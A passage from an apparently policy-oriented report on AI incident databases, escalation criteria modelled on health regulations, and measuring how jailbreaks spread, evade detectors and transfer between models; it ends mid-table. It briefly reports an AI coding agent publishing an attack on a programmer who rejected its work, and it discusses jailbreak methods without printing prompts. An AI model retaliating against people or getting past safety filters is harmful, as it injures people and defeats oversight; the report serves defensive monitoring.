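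The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), dated 1 October, contains the editors' current rules. A "report" is a source document, and an "incident" is the editors' short account of an event. To create an incident, editors need a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. They test the causal role by considering whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

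Each incident has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. An optional note can explain a difficult decision or record a later development.

Before creating a new record, editors search for an existing one on the same incident and, if they find it, add the new report there. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation, editors add the regulator's notice to the original record. One record can collect sources over several years.

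An event counts as near harm if somebody outside the AI system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. The rules usually exclude events in which a built-in safeguard worked, such as a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down. They would presumably also exclude a jailbreak attempt that a model's own safeguards block.

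In the database, a working jailbreak that nobody has yet used to do harm is generally an "issue", a category close to the OECD's "hazard". Editors keep issues separate from incidents, so anyone using the database for early warning would need to check both.

### Risk and security trackers

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is part of a wider effort to help organisations manage AI risks. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* lists incident tracking among the projects of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, alongside collections of risks and mitigations. The incident-sharing scheme of MITRE, a US non-profit, comes from cybersecurity and accompanies ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

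Misuse does not always fit clearly into either the security or the harm schemes. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a May 2026 workshop, describes the agency's plans for one strand of work on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. But McGregor, who co-wrote the database's editorial guide, told the workshop that misuse counts as a security incident if the operator intended the model to refuse the request.

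On that view, a security scheme might record a jailbreak while a database of harms records the fraud it enabled. Readers could connect the two records only if they shared an identifier. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, announced plans for such an identifier because they expected that no single database could index every incident.

### The OECD's reporting form

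The common reporting framework by Perset and colleagues lists 29 criteria, which are in effect the fields of a form. They began with 88 criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, AIM, an OECD portal on product recalls and an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to cover other essential details. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory.

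| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; details of the submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; countries; name and version of the system; its developer or deployer |
| Harm (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; link to unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet (3) | None | Affected groups; effects on human rights; relevant OECD AI principles |
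| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; link to interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

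A submitter can complete the mandatory part of the form without giving the date, the country or the name of the AI system. Perset and colleagues kept the list of mandatory fields short to make reporting easier, and an organisation that adopts the form can make more fields mandatory. The severity field accepts hazards as well as incidents, so people could report a jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone.

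Two of the fields would cause problems for tracking misuse. The field on how the system relates to the incident puts overreliance and intentional misuse in the same category, so it would group a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong diagnosis with a stalker who uses facial recognition to follow someone. Submitters can explain the difference in words, but software that counts only the categories would miss it. The field for steps to reproduce the incident is also a problem, because the steps for a jailbreak may be the jailbreak method itself.

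The framework does not replace national reporting rules or give guidance on how developers or authorities should prevent or correct a problem. Perset and colleagues suggest that some regions or sectors may want further guidelines, for example to obtain information on causes and mitigations from companies with privileged access. Laws on privacy, intellectual property and security still limit what countries can share.

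### Why people report, or don't

Even a well-designed form is useless if the people with the information do not fill it in. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND identify seven choices that shape a reporting system:

- whether its purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold somebody accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
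- whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents;
- whether it accepts hazards and near misses or only actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether reporters are anonymous, confidential or openly named;
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing the information or taking regulatory action.

A reporting system's purpose affects most of its other design choices. A company is less likely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it, so systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare. The US aviation regulator dealt with this by having NASA run its voluntary reporting system. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. The system has received over two million reports since 1975.

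The same model did not work for railways, where only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part in NASA's confidential reporting system. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

Incident reporting systems could collect much more information if they accepted near misses. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while about 82 per cent caused none. It is uncertain whether AI incidents follow a similar pattern, but if they do, a system limited to actual harm would miss most of the evidence.

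The wording of a reporting duty also matters. Some US state laws exempted companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report such breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

Existing AI incident databases have little official support. Wei and Heim note that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

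### Can the records show persistence, spread and re-emergence?

A bulletin would need five pieces of information to apply the measures in the previous section. The OECD's form, its monitor and the AI Incident Database each provide only some of them.

| Information | OECD form | AIM | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | Optional date of first known occurrence | Date of occurrence | One incident date |
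| Latest detection | No field | Articles from the first four days | Dates of the attached reports |
| Jurisdictions | Optional list of countries | Country | Usually in the title or description |
| Earlier incidents | No field | Grouping of similar events | Links to variants and related incidents |
| Closure | No field | None among the main published fields | Optional note on later developments |

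The OECD form lets a submitter select several countries but has only one date, so a report that lists Spain, Italy and Poland will not show how long the threat took to spread from the first country to the third. The date is for the first known occurrence, which may be long before anyone detected the problem. Operators of an early-warning system need both the occurrence date and the detection date to know how quickly they noticed a threat.

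Dates in the AI Incident Database can have several meanings. Editors prefer the date of the harmful event. If they cannot establish it, they may use the date of the first known harm, the earliest event in a series, the filing of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the publication of the main source. One of the database's editors describes finding the first date of harm as time-consuming. A researcher who measured the interval between two incidents could therefore be comparing the date of an accident with the filing date of a lawsuit.

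Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. Database editors could count the scandal as one incident or count the harm to each family separately.

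The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) contains something similar to a classification by persistence and re-emergence, but for news coverage. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and identifies increasing, intermittent and declining patterns of coverage. These patterns describe each theme's share of the coverage, so a theme may be declining while the threat is growing. For example, if reports on a theme rise from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, its share falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

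### Variants of one incident

The AI Incident Database has the most developed rules for linking incidents. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" because they expected generative AI to produce far more incidents than editors could describe one by one. They also wanted to collect many inputs that had led to harm, so developers could use them in safety tests.

In the database, a variant is a distinct incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. In epidemiology, a variant is an altered form of the threat, so a bulletin that borrowed from both fields would have to choose one meaning.

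Suppose a gang uses a voice-cloning product to impersonate people's children and get money from their parents in Spain. It later does the same in Italy with the same product, and the Italian case is a variant of the Spanish one. If the gang then repeats the fraud in Poland with another company's product, Atherton and McGregor's rules would make the Polish case a "related incident" because the system is different. Somebody who counted only the original incident and its variants would find two countries, although the gang had used the same method in three.

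Jailbreaks would raise the same problem. A jailbreak for one company's model has spread if it starts to work on another's, but the database normally cannot treat incidents on the two models as variants of each other, because it groups incidents by system. An early-warning bulletin would often need to group them by method.

Researchers could use related-incident links to find incidents that share a method, but editors also link incidents that share an actor, a campaign, a lawsuit or a response. Researchers would have to read the records to tell which links represent a shared method.

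Large campaigns also complicate the count. Under the guide, editors can create one incident for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a notable episode within it, such as a fake video of a particular politician. Both records can be useful, and the same source may support both, but adding them together would count the episode twice. WOAH avoids this problem by publishing separate totals for disease events and outbreaks, and an AI bulletin could do the same for campaigns and episodes.

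### Missing causes

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Marko Grobelnik, who co-chaired the OECD expert group that oversaw the reporting form, criticised current monitoring systems for failing to explain why incidents happen. "At this moment, we don't have any notion of causality," he said (Business Standard, 2026).

The OECD form requires submitters to state whether the AI system was a direct cause of the incident, a contributing factor or linked to it in another way. These categories do not explain why the system failed. If a self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes, the submitter can select "direct cause" without knowing why the car misread the sign.

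Paeth and colleagues argued in 2024 that some uncertainty about the causes of incidents is unavoidable, because establishing a cause means knowing what would have happened without the AI system, and because companies may have lost the relevant logs or never kept them. Their partial solution is to record the uncertainty. One set of labels in the database marks each technical cause as either known or potential, and analysts had applied these labels to 188 incidents by then.

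This approach makes the records less misleading, but finding causes would require investigators with access to the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested an investigative safety board to analyse the root causes of significant AI incidents. Such a board could examine only a small proportion of cases, so most records would still rely on provisional explanations.

A bulletin can count reports and countries without knowing what caused an incident, but deciding which reports belong together is much harder. Two fraudulent letters may look alike even though one criminal used a jailbreak and the other used a model with no safeguards. If the bulletin's staff treat them as one threat, they will overstate how far the jailbreak has spread, and a developer's fix for the jailbreak will not affect the second criminal.

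### A possible record layout

The layout below is this report's own proposal. It keeps the OECD form as the record of a single event but makes the date, country and AI system mandatory, though "unknown" is allowed. It adds a second record for the threat, which links all events involving the same method. The example is an invented jailbreak.

| Added field | Record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of detection and receipt | Event | Detected 10 March; received 2 April |
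| Known or probable cause | Event | Filter did not check one file type; probable |
| Threat identifier and case definition | Threat | J-14: any prompt hidden in that file type |
| First report from each country and platform | Threat | Spain and platform A, 10 March; Italy and platform B, 5 May |
| Latest detection | Threat | 20 June |
| Who searched, and from when | Threat | Company A from 1 March; company B from 1 May |
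| Links to other threats, with the reason | Threat | J-9: same method, different file type |
| Status, date and evidence | Threat | Silent on 20 December after six months without a report |
| Earlier closures and corrections | Threat | None |

The search dates change how a reader would interpret the spread to platform B. Company B found the jailbreak four days after starting to look for it, so people may already have been using it there for months. The links are also more specific than the database's related-incident links because each one includes the reason for the connection.

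Wei and Heim point out that longer forms discourage people from reporting. Submitters would therefore fill in only the event record, and they could send a short first version and add the cause later. The bulletin's staff would maintain the threat record, because a submitter who has seen one case usually cannot know how many similar cases there have been.

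## Deciding when an incident needs an international response

Once staff have recorded an incident, somebody has to decide whether other countries need to know about it or help deal with it. Passing an incident to a higher or international level of response is called escalation. If the rule for escalation is too loose, authorities abroad will receive so many notices that they stop reading them, and if it is too strict, they will learn about serious threats too late. The International Health Regulations contain such a rule for disease outbreaks. Researchers published a detailed proposal for AI in 2026 and tried it on ten incidents.

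### Four questions about an outbreak

Under the 2005 text of the regulations, a country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For other events, officials answer four questions from Annex 2 of the regulations, which *Global Public Health Security* lists:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
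- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Does it pose a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries first have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, so a notice can take up to three days. If fewer than two answers are yes, officials following the chart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* do not notify WHO for now and reassess the event when they know more.

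No single question decides the outcome. A serious outbreak of a familiar disease in a remote area may produce only one "yes" answer, while a mild but unusual infection that could spread abroad produces two.

Amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025 introduced the "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing public health emergency of international concern. WHO's Director-General decides whether an event has reached either level, which is separate from a country's decision to notify WHO. The studies of Annex 2 described below predate these amendments.

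*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) measured how accurately the four questions identify events that countries should report. The questions selected 95.6 per cent of the events that warranted a notice (the sensitivity), but also 62 per cent of those that did not (a specificity of 38 per cent). Of all the events selected, 35.5 per cent warranted a notice.

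Edelstein and colleagues considered this acceptable as long as WHO received few notifications, a condition AI incidents might not meet. The three figures imply that about a quarter of the events in the study warranted a notice, and the proportion for AI could be much lower. If it were 1 per cent, a test with the same accuracy applied to 1,000 AI incidents would flag nine or ten of the ten that warranted a notice, along with about 614 that did not.

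Officials seem to use the four questions. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76 per cent of officials said they based their decisions to notify WHO mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5 per cent said they had ever decided not to report a potential emergency. Their reasons included applying the questions too late and, in one answer, "maybe fear of its impact". The answers were self-reported, and some officials may have been reluctant to admit concealing an outbreak.

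### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a comparable rule for AI. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor goes through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident? If the answer is a confident no, the assessor discards it. If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays in the process while somebody investigates.
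2. Does the applicable law exclude the field in which people used the system, such as defence?
3. Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's loss of confirmed control over a system. Any of them leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm.
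4. Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, the assessor scores them together.
5. Has there been harm in one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. Has the harm occurred in more than one jurisdiction, or is it spreading in a way that requires action abroad?
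7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others, even though the incident itself is contained?
8. Did somebody narrowly avert a level 4 or 5 incident, and could the same failure affect other developers' systems or other countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means they should share information or offer support. "Discard" means no international response is necessary, though national authorities may still act. A yes at step 3, 5 or 7 leads to an escalation, a yes at step 8 leads to an alert, and step 6 can lead to either.

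The third step is modelled on the list of diseases that countries must always report. In the later steps, one yes can be enough, whereas Annex 2 of the health regulations requires two.

Gomez and colleagues give two versions of how steps 5 and 6 fit together. In their flowchart, an incident is escalated if the harm is severe or if it occurs in two countries. In their shorter summary, escalation requires both severe harm and spread across borders, and a less severe cross-border incident gets an alert. If the same fault made a shopping chatbot overcharge one customer in France and another in Belgium by €20 each, the incident would be escalated under the flowchart but would get an alert at most under the summary.

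Step 6 also involves judging whether the affected country can cope by itself. For health emergencies, this judgment has some basis, because the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations report every year on 15 capacities, such as surveillance. No equivalent reporting exists for AI incidents, so an assessor would have to guess or ask the country during the emergency.

### The ten test incidents

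Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Level 4 harm in several countries |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
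| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An AI coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Potential for severe harm if such behaviour spread |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
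| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not in the causal chain |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm from linked incidents |
| A network linked to the same agency published propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm |

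The last case is a component of the one before it, so only four of the five escalations are separate cases.

Some of the other outcomes are open to dispute. The assessors discarded the military case at step 2, although it had the highest estimated severity of the ten. The longer description of that step excludes no fields, which would have let the case continue. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding a "refer out" option for serious military incidents. In the ricin case, nobody had established whether AI played a part, and OpenAI and Indian investigators held the records that might settle the question. Under step 1, an unclear case should stay open, and Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status.

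The coding agent's case qualified for an alert under the near-miss criterion, even though nobody had stopped the agent before it published its attack. The assessors reasoned that similar behaviour could cause severe harm if it became common among AI agents. That may be a good reason to warn others, but calling the incident a near miss stretches the definition.

A more general problem is that the same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and scored them. It had no independent set of correct answers, so the test cannot produce sensitivity and specificity figures like those for Annex 2. The cases were also mostly prominent and chosen to cover different types of risk, so they give little idea of how many ordinary incidents the framework would escalate unnecessarily. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and recommend exercises with policymakers,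 developers and the public.

A 2011 study of Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations offers a model for testing how officials judge which incidents need an international response. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited the offices responsible for the regulations in 193 countries to decide whether each of ten fictitious events required a notice to WHO. An expert panel assessed the same events independently, so the officials' answers could be compared with each other and with the experts' answers. For AI, organisers could send ten invented incidents to officials in many countries, and include several that clearly need no international response.

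### What the severity scores rest on

The Grok and psychological harm cases are the hardest to score, because each involves many smaller harms. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, and Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score level 2 or 3. For psychological harm, they cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis or mania. They also cite reports of deaths and hospitalisations.

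The accounts of the two cases, the Grok images and the psychological harm, conflict. According to one passage, both escalated at the severity step, after the assessors had grouped the individual harms. According to another, neither reached level 4 in any single category, and both escalated because the harm crossed borders. The Grok images have an aggregate score of 3 in the detailed results, but the discussion puts them at 4 to 5. The psychological harm has an aggregate score of 4 in the detailed results.

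These inconsistencies are possible because the framework has no formula for an aggregate score. One approach would be to count victims within a category, so that a privacy violation becomes severe once it affects enough people. This would require a table showing how many victims raise a harm from level 3 to level 4. The scale the team used, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has numerical thresholds for tangible harms but none that fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity.

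Another approach would be to combine categories, so that level 3 harm to privacy and level 3 harm to civil rights could together count as level 4. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories, but the assessors could not combine these ratings because step 5 of the framework requires level 4 in a single category.

The score of 4 for psychological harm therefore seems to rest on the assessors' overall impression of the deaths, the hospitalisations and the 500,000 users. But the 500,000 figure counts people who show signs of illness in a given week, and some of them may have been ill before they used a chatbot. The deaths alone would justify a high score if chatbots caused them, but the assessors had only medium confidence in AI's causal role. The severity score thus depends partly on a causal question that they could not settle.

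The scale also doesn't account for who the victims are. Nearly 10 per cent of the Grok content that one investigation recovered showed children in sexual situations, yet those images received the same score as images of adults. Gomez and colleagues recommend higher scores for harm to children and other vulnerable people.

The Grok case, with an aggregate score of 3, escalates under the flowchart because the harm occurred in several countries, but it gets only an alert under the shorter summary. One way to reconcile the two versions would be to require at least level 3 harm before an incident can escalate for affecting several countries. That rule would still escalate the Grok images but not the case of the two overcharged shoppers.

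### Why rules miss incidents

The exercise also led Gomez and colleagues to four weaknesses in existing AI rules, mainly those of the EU and California, that they expect to cause under-detection:

1. Many rules wait for confirmed harm, even when the danger is obvious beforehand.
2. They assess each incident separately, so a large number of small harms never becomes a serious incident.
3. Some thresholds are impractical to test, such as whether an incident infringes legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.
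4. They look for events with a beginning and an end, although some harms are continuous.

The first weakness arises because a developer may see a dangerous event, such as a model helping somebody design a weapon, but not its consequences. The team would allow escalation before harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. The EU's drug early-warning system goes further because it never requires harm to occur before it notifies countries of a new substance.

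For the third weakness, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) suggests defining measurable substitutes for legal concepts before an incident occurs. An official who has to decide the same day may be unable to use a threshold that seems clear to a lawyer with months to prepare. Officials could work through real cases to find which concepts need substitutes.

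Better thresholds would work only with agreed definitions and access to data. An assessor cannot score a type of harm that nobody has defined, or detect a pattern across five companies' records without access to them.

### Incidents with a common cause

The proposal to assess related incidents together draws on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of computer systems at financial companies. According to Gomez and colleagues, its detailed rules classify an incident as major if it affects a critical service and passes thresholds such as 100,000 clients, 24 hours or two member states. Companies must also combine related incidents with the same root cause. Suppose a faulty software update causes three outages at a bank, each affecting a different 40,000 clients. Each outage falls below the 100,000-client threshold, but together they pass it by affecting 120,000.

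One passage in their account describes DORA as combining incidents that share a cause "or" occur within the same six months. Taken literally, this would group a power failure in January with an unrelated software fault in May. It makes more sense to require both a common cause and a time limit, as their own framework does. It recognises three kinds of common cause:

- a technical cause, such as the same model or training data, with a limit of about 30 days between incidents;
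- a contextual cause, such as the same kind of product or group of users, with a limit of about 60 days;
- a capability cause, meaning that the same behaviour arises in different models, with a limit of about 90 days.

The limits are longer for the second and third kinds because evidence from several companies takes longer to collect. A single company can reliably check only for technical causes. Checking for the other two requires a central body with access to reports from many companies.

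The Russian influence campaign exposed two gaps in this scheme. First, analysts linked its incidents months or years after they occurred, when the limits had already expired, and the framework has no procedure for reopening incidents. Second, the three kinds of cause cover AI systems and how people use them, but not a common culprit, which is what connected these incidents. According to Gomez and Machado, some campaigns of this type left no trace in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them. A central body that received data only from AI companies would have missed them too.

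### Harms with no clear start

Grouping does not solve the problem of continuous harm. If a chatbot with users worldwide harms a small proportion of them every week, the harm always crosses borders and step 6 always has the same result. An assessor who escalates on that basis will never be able to stop, and escalation will soon mean nothing, but declining to escalate means ignoring a harm that may affect hundreds of thousands of people.

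Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions" and propose tolerance-based monitoring for them. Authorities would establish the usual rate of harm and escalate when the rate rose abnormally. Financial companies treat fraud similarly, expecting some losses every month and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance.

The first of the proposal's three stages is to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has published estimates of users with signs of mental illness, while Anthropic's researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", such as conversations that might distort a user's sense of reality. They found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the interactions they studied. These figures measure different things, so nobody can compare or combine them. The second stage is to replace occasional studies with continuous monitoring. The third is for authorities to decide what counts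 as abnormal, such as a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a rate above a fixed level.

Suppose the agreed baseline is 70 affected users per 100,000 each week, with a tolerance of 20 per cent, so authorities would escalate if the rate rose above 84. If the company recalculated the baseline every quarter and the rate rose by 10 per cent each time, the rate could more than double in two years without ever exceeding the tolerance. With the original baseline, authorities would escalate in the second quarter.

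A fixed baseline treats the starting rate as normal, so a company that began with a poor safety record could keep it indefinitely without exceeding the tolerance. Authorities would need to judge separately whether the starting rate was acceptable. They would also need to know when a company changed its detection method, because better detection can look like an increase in misuse, as it does with drugs.

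### Spread is a criterion, but persistence is not

The framework has separate steps for spread and common causes, but none for persistence. Gomez and colleagues considered making the duration of a disruption a separate criterion but included it in severity and irreversibility instead. Step 6 covers whether harm is still spreading or accumulating, but only as a yes or no on the day of the assessment, so it does not show whether the threat has lasted a week or three years.

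A threat can therefore last for a long time without escalating. Suppose criminals use the same jailbreak for small frauds in one country on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September. Each gap is longer than 90 days, so the assessor scores each fraud separately and probably discards all three. Yet reports arrived in each of the first three quarters, so persistence measured by quarter is 100 per cent.

A similar problem arises when a threat returns after the time limit has passed. The assessor treats it as an individual incident, even if authorities are on record as having declared the threat over.

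A trivial fault can last for years without requiring an international response, which is a good argument against making persistence a trigger for escalation. A more modest change would be to use persistence at step 4. If a threat had produced reports in most quarters of the past year, or had returned after its case was closed, the assessor would score all the related reports together regardless of the time limit. The same exception could apply when new evidence connected old incidents, as in the Russian campaign. Combining a year of reports would push more cases over the severity threshold, so the change would need testing on ordinary incidents to see how many extra notices it produced.

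## Tracking the spread of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are hard to track because anyone can copy one, reword it and try it on another model. A bulletin's staff would have to decide what counts as a single jailbreak before measuring how long it lasts or how far it spreads.

### Prompts, methods and harmful uses

Suppose someone posts a prompt that gets a chatbot to write phishing emails. Within a month, other people post 40 reworded versions, and criminals use them to defraud 15 people. The bulletin could count 41 prompts, one method or 15 frauds. If the developer then blocks 30 of the prompts, the number of working prompts falls by about three-quarters, but the method still works and the frauds may continue at the same rate.

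The method is the most useful unit for early warning because defenders have to block it. Staff could list the prompts as versions of the method and record each harmful use as a separate event. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes an "exploit", the reusable text that gets a model to comply, from a "payload", the harmful request that a user attaches to it. People can use the same exploit to request malware one day and a scam letter the next. A bulletin that grouped reports by payload would list these as two threats.

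Some jailbreaks work for only one request and are harder to divide this way. Piet and colleagues exclude them from their data, reasoning that people are less likely to reuse them.

Staff would also need their own definition of a successful jailbreak. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strict safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information from it on subjects including explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Under a broader definition, any answer the safeguards were meant to block would count. Ideally, someone who did not work for the developer would test the claims for the bulletin.

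### How jailbreak prompts spread in 2023

The best evidence on how jailbreaks spread online covers the first year after ChatGPT's release. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks among them, posted from 803 accounts.

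About 79 per cent of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept producing them for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active account refined and shared 36 over 250 days. Together, the 28 accounts shared only about 250 prompts, at most 18 per cent of the total, so monitoring only the most persistent accounts would have missed most of the activity.

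Shen and colleagues used software to compare the wording of the prompts and sort them into 131 groups of similar prompts, which they call "communities". Small and large groups differed greatly.

| | Small groups (fewer than nine prompts) | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all groups | 91% | 9% |
| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts | 2 | 24 |
| Average time from first to last prompt | 42 days | 208 days |

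Shen and colleagues plausibly suggest that effective jailbreaks attract more people, who then write more versions. But part of the difference in duration comes from the grouping itself, because a group of 40 prompts will usually span a longer period than a group of two, even if people post them at random times.

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One group of prompts was on Discord for 109 days before it reached websites and 142 days before it reached Reddit. To avoid detection, its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly. A bulletin that relied on public sources would have recorded these prompts more than three months late.

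Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreak prompts until September 2023, when websites began to supply over 75 per cent of them. An observer who watched only Reddit and Discord could have concluded that jailbreaking was declining.

The earliest and most widely spread group of jailbreak prompts lasted from 8 January to 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues think it may have ended because OpenAI and other developers kept fixing the weakness. But prompts can remain online after they stop working, so time online is a poor measure of how long a prompt is dangerous. One highly effective prompt stayed online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 per cent of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Small changes of wording then raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from about 48 to 86 per cent.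 A bulletin that tracked exact wordings would have recorded the method as over while it still worked.

A source can also stop updating for reasons unrelated to whether its jailbreaks are still in use. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the prompts that worked, stopped updating after May 2023. Piet and colleagues say it was maintained until 2024, and they used votes from throughout 2023. Perhaps voting continued after new prompts stopped arriving. Anyone who measured persistence by new prompts alone would have recorded every jailbreak on the site as ending in the same month.

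The study does not measure spread between countries, and it counts shared prompts without showing how many people used them to cause harm. It also mainly covers ChatGPT, because the researchers searched for communities that discussed ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, a website that required users to name the target model, about 93 per cent of jailbreak prompts were for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

### Detectors that go out of date

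Developers can search their own records for jailbreaks, but the software they use may become less accurate as jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

If a company received 1,000 jailbreak attempts in each of those months, its detector would find 998 at the start and 945 at the end. The company would report a fall of about 5 per cent even though the number of attempts had not changed. An error of that size would mislead few people about a common method, but it would matter more if the missed attempts all used one new method, because the company would then not report that method at all.

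Weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed in this test from 4 to 0.3 per cent, with false alarms on 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. Each week the detector labelled the latest requests itself and then trained on those labels. This works only if jailbreaks change gradually, since a detector that does not recognise a new method will label it harmless and then train on the mistake.

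Piet and colleagues therefore built a second tool for unfamiliar methods. It separates the suspected exploit from its payload, attaches the exploit to several other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. This tool missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector, but caught some that the detector did not. It could serve as event-based surveillance alongside the detector's routine counts.

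Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is a problem when jailbreaks are rare. If 100 of a million conversations contain a jailbreak, the detector will find nearly all of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. Only about one flag in eleven will be correct, so a company would have to check its flags before submitting figures to a bulletin.

These results may overstate how well the detector would work today. The jailbreaks are from 2023, and for part of the data Piet and colleagues simulated each jailbreak's usage based on its votes on JailbreakChat. They also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector, and they left out jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation.

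### Transfer between models

No 2026 study appears to have repeated Shen and colleagues' measurement of how jailbreaks spread between platforms. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) comes fairly close. It examines posts from underground and dark-web forums to find out whether criminals are adopting AI tools, but it covers AI tools in general and does not follow individual jailbreaks from one forum to another.

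Researchers have more often measured transfer, or how frequently a jailbreak developed on one model works on another. Results vary widely. *ICON* (2026) took prompts that had succeeded on one model and tried them unchanged on others, with high success rates. *JailBound* (2026) developed its attacks on a small open model and found much weaker transfer to a closed one, which users can reach only through its developer's service.

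| Study | Developed on | Tried on | Success rate |
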